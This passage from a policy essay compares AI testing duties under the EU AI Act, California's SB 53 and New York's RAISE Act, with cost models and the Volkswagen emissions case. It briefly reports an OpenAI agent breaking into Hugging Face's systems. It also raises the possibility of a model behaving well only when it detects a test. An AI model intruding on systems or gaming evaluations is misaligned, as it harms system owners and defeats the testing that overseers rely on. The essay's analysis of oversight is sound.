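Comparing 21,000 with 200 exaggerates the difference, because an American test order usually meant new studies, while a European registration could rely on old studies or on predictions from similar chemicals. The European registrations were also often of poor quality. The European Chemicals Agency checked 286 registrations in 2018 and found important safety information missing from about three quarters of them, though it had picked many because it suspected gaps. A duty to supply data clearly brought the regulator much more information, but the figures don't show how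 much of it was new or how many injuries it prevented.

### The AI Act beside the laws of California and New York

Like REACH, the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to produce the evidence itself. The main American state laws on the most powerful models rely more on disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

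California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing whether a model could cause a catastrophe. They must also publish a summary of their assessments before releasing a new model. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies powers to check their claims.

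The 2025 bill for New York's RAISE Act was stricter than the current version. It required a safety protocol that described in detail how the developer's testing assessed the ways a model could cause serious harm. Amendments replaced that text with one much closer to California's. Under the current version, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers its own thresholds for judging whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), it applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which must register with the state and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

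| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | The provider, subject to the state of the art | The developer | The developer |
| When skipping a test is a breach | Whenever Article 55 requires it | When the developer's framework promises it | When the developer's framework promises it |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
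| Deeming rule for a skipped test | No | No | No |

The state laws do create a testing duty of a kind, because a developer that promises virology tests before every release must run them. But the developer decides how much to promise in its framework. One that expects worrying results, which it would have to summarise in public, has a reason to promise less. Polinsky and Shavell describe this effect on the decision to test, and here it applies earlier, when the developer writes its framework. Publication also gives developers a reason to promise more, since journalists, customers and rival firms can compare frameworks, and one that promises little looks bad. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to tell how strong that pressure is.

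The fines are also small. A single $1 million fine would not close Veldkamp's €1.5 million gap even if the company were certain to pay it, and a $3 million fine would do so only if Veldkamp thought it would more likely than not have to pay. Fines could add up if a developer committed several violations at once, but for companies of the size these laws cover, they probably deter less than the publicity does.

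Civil claims could add to the pressure. IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes that only New York's attorney general can enforce the RAISE Act and that it gives individuals no right to sue. But under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), the Act's duties are "cumulative" with those in other laws, so an injured person could still sue for negligence and use the firm's failure to keep a promise in its framework as evidence.

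A law that depends on defined incidents can also miss important ones. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had opposed the law but then asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

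### Will firms run only the tests that the law names?

A common objection to testing duties is that firms will run the required test and stop. Polinsky and Shavell give two American examples. Bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but they don't have to test them for heavier riders or test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a particular flame for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test for longer or test whether the smoke is poisonous.

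Veldkamp's figures show why a firm might stop there. Suppose a narrow evaluation costs €100,000 and catches one danger in four. If it satisfies the law, and courts treat a company that ran it as ignorant of whatever it missed, the average cost is

0.1 + 0.1 × (0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 15) = €1.725m.

That is well below the €3 million for the full evaluation. The company obeys the law and usually learns nothing.

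A required test can fail to show how a product performs in ordinary use, as happened with Volkswagen's diesel cars. A 2014 West Virginia University study used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, although both had passed the official laboratory test. Volkswagen had installed software that detected the test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and turned on the full emission controls only during it. The company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

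Volkswagen's engineers knew what their cars emitted, so the case involves fraud rather than ignorance, and a deeming rule would have added nothing. A single scandal is also a poor guide to how often firms cheat. A better one is a wider study from the same year by the International Council on Clean Transportation, which had commissioned the West Virginia tests. It found that the road emissions of 15 modern diesels averaged about seven times the European limit. Many makers had evidently designed their cars to do well in a predictable laboratory test, and in most cases nobody has shown that this was illegal.

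Formal compliance can also hide what a firm would prefer not to know. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind the official procedures. The paper concludes that AI rules should require evidence that firms really engage with risks, though a regulator will find that much harder to check than a completed form.

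The usual reply is that the law shouldn't name the tests at all. Under the state-of-the-art standard in Article 55, a provider that runs only a cheap, outdated test is in breach. In the example, suppose that courts attribute to Veldkamp whatever a state-of-the-art evaluation would have found, and do so in 60% of cases. The narrow evaluation now costs

0.1 + 0.1 × (0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 66) = €5.55m,

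and the full one is cheaper again. The break-even point is 20%, only slightly higher than for a company that ran no test.

This reply holds only if courts and regulators second-guess a company that did some testing as readily as one that did none, and they probably won't. A company with a plausible test report can produce experts who say its testing was adequate, which also makes negligence harder to show. If courts attributed knowledge to such a company in 10% of cases, the narrow evaluation would cost about €2.4 million and Veldkamp would choose it.

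The standard also depends on what the leading companies do. If they all neglect a danger, a provider can argue that the state of the art doesn't include a test for it. Courts can reject this argument. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a court held a tugboat owner negligent for not carrying a working radio receiver, although few tugs had one. But a judge can more easily see that a tug needs a radio than specify an evaluation that no laboratory has designed.

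An open standard therefore works better with a minimum list attached, such as the four risks in the Code of Practice. The list makes an omission easy to prove, while firms must still look for risks that aren't on it to meet the standard.

Neither will catch a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Volkswagen's cars did this because of software written for the purpose, but a model could do it without anyone programming it to. Volkswagen was exposed by a test that the company had not designed and its cars did not detect. The AI Office has the power to evaluate models itself, and its evaluations could expose the same behaviour in AI. A provider that expects an independent evaluation has more reason to run a thorough one first, because a narrow test would no longer keep the danger hidden.
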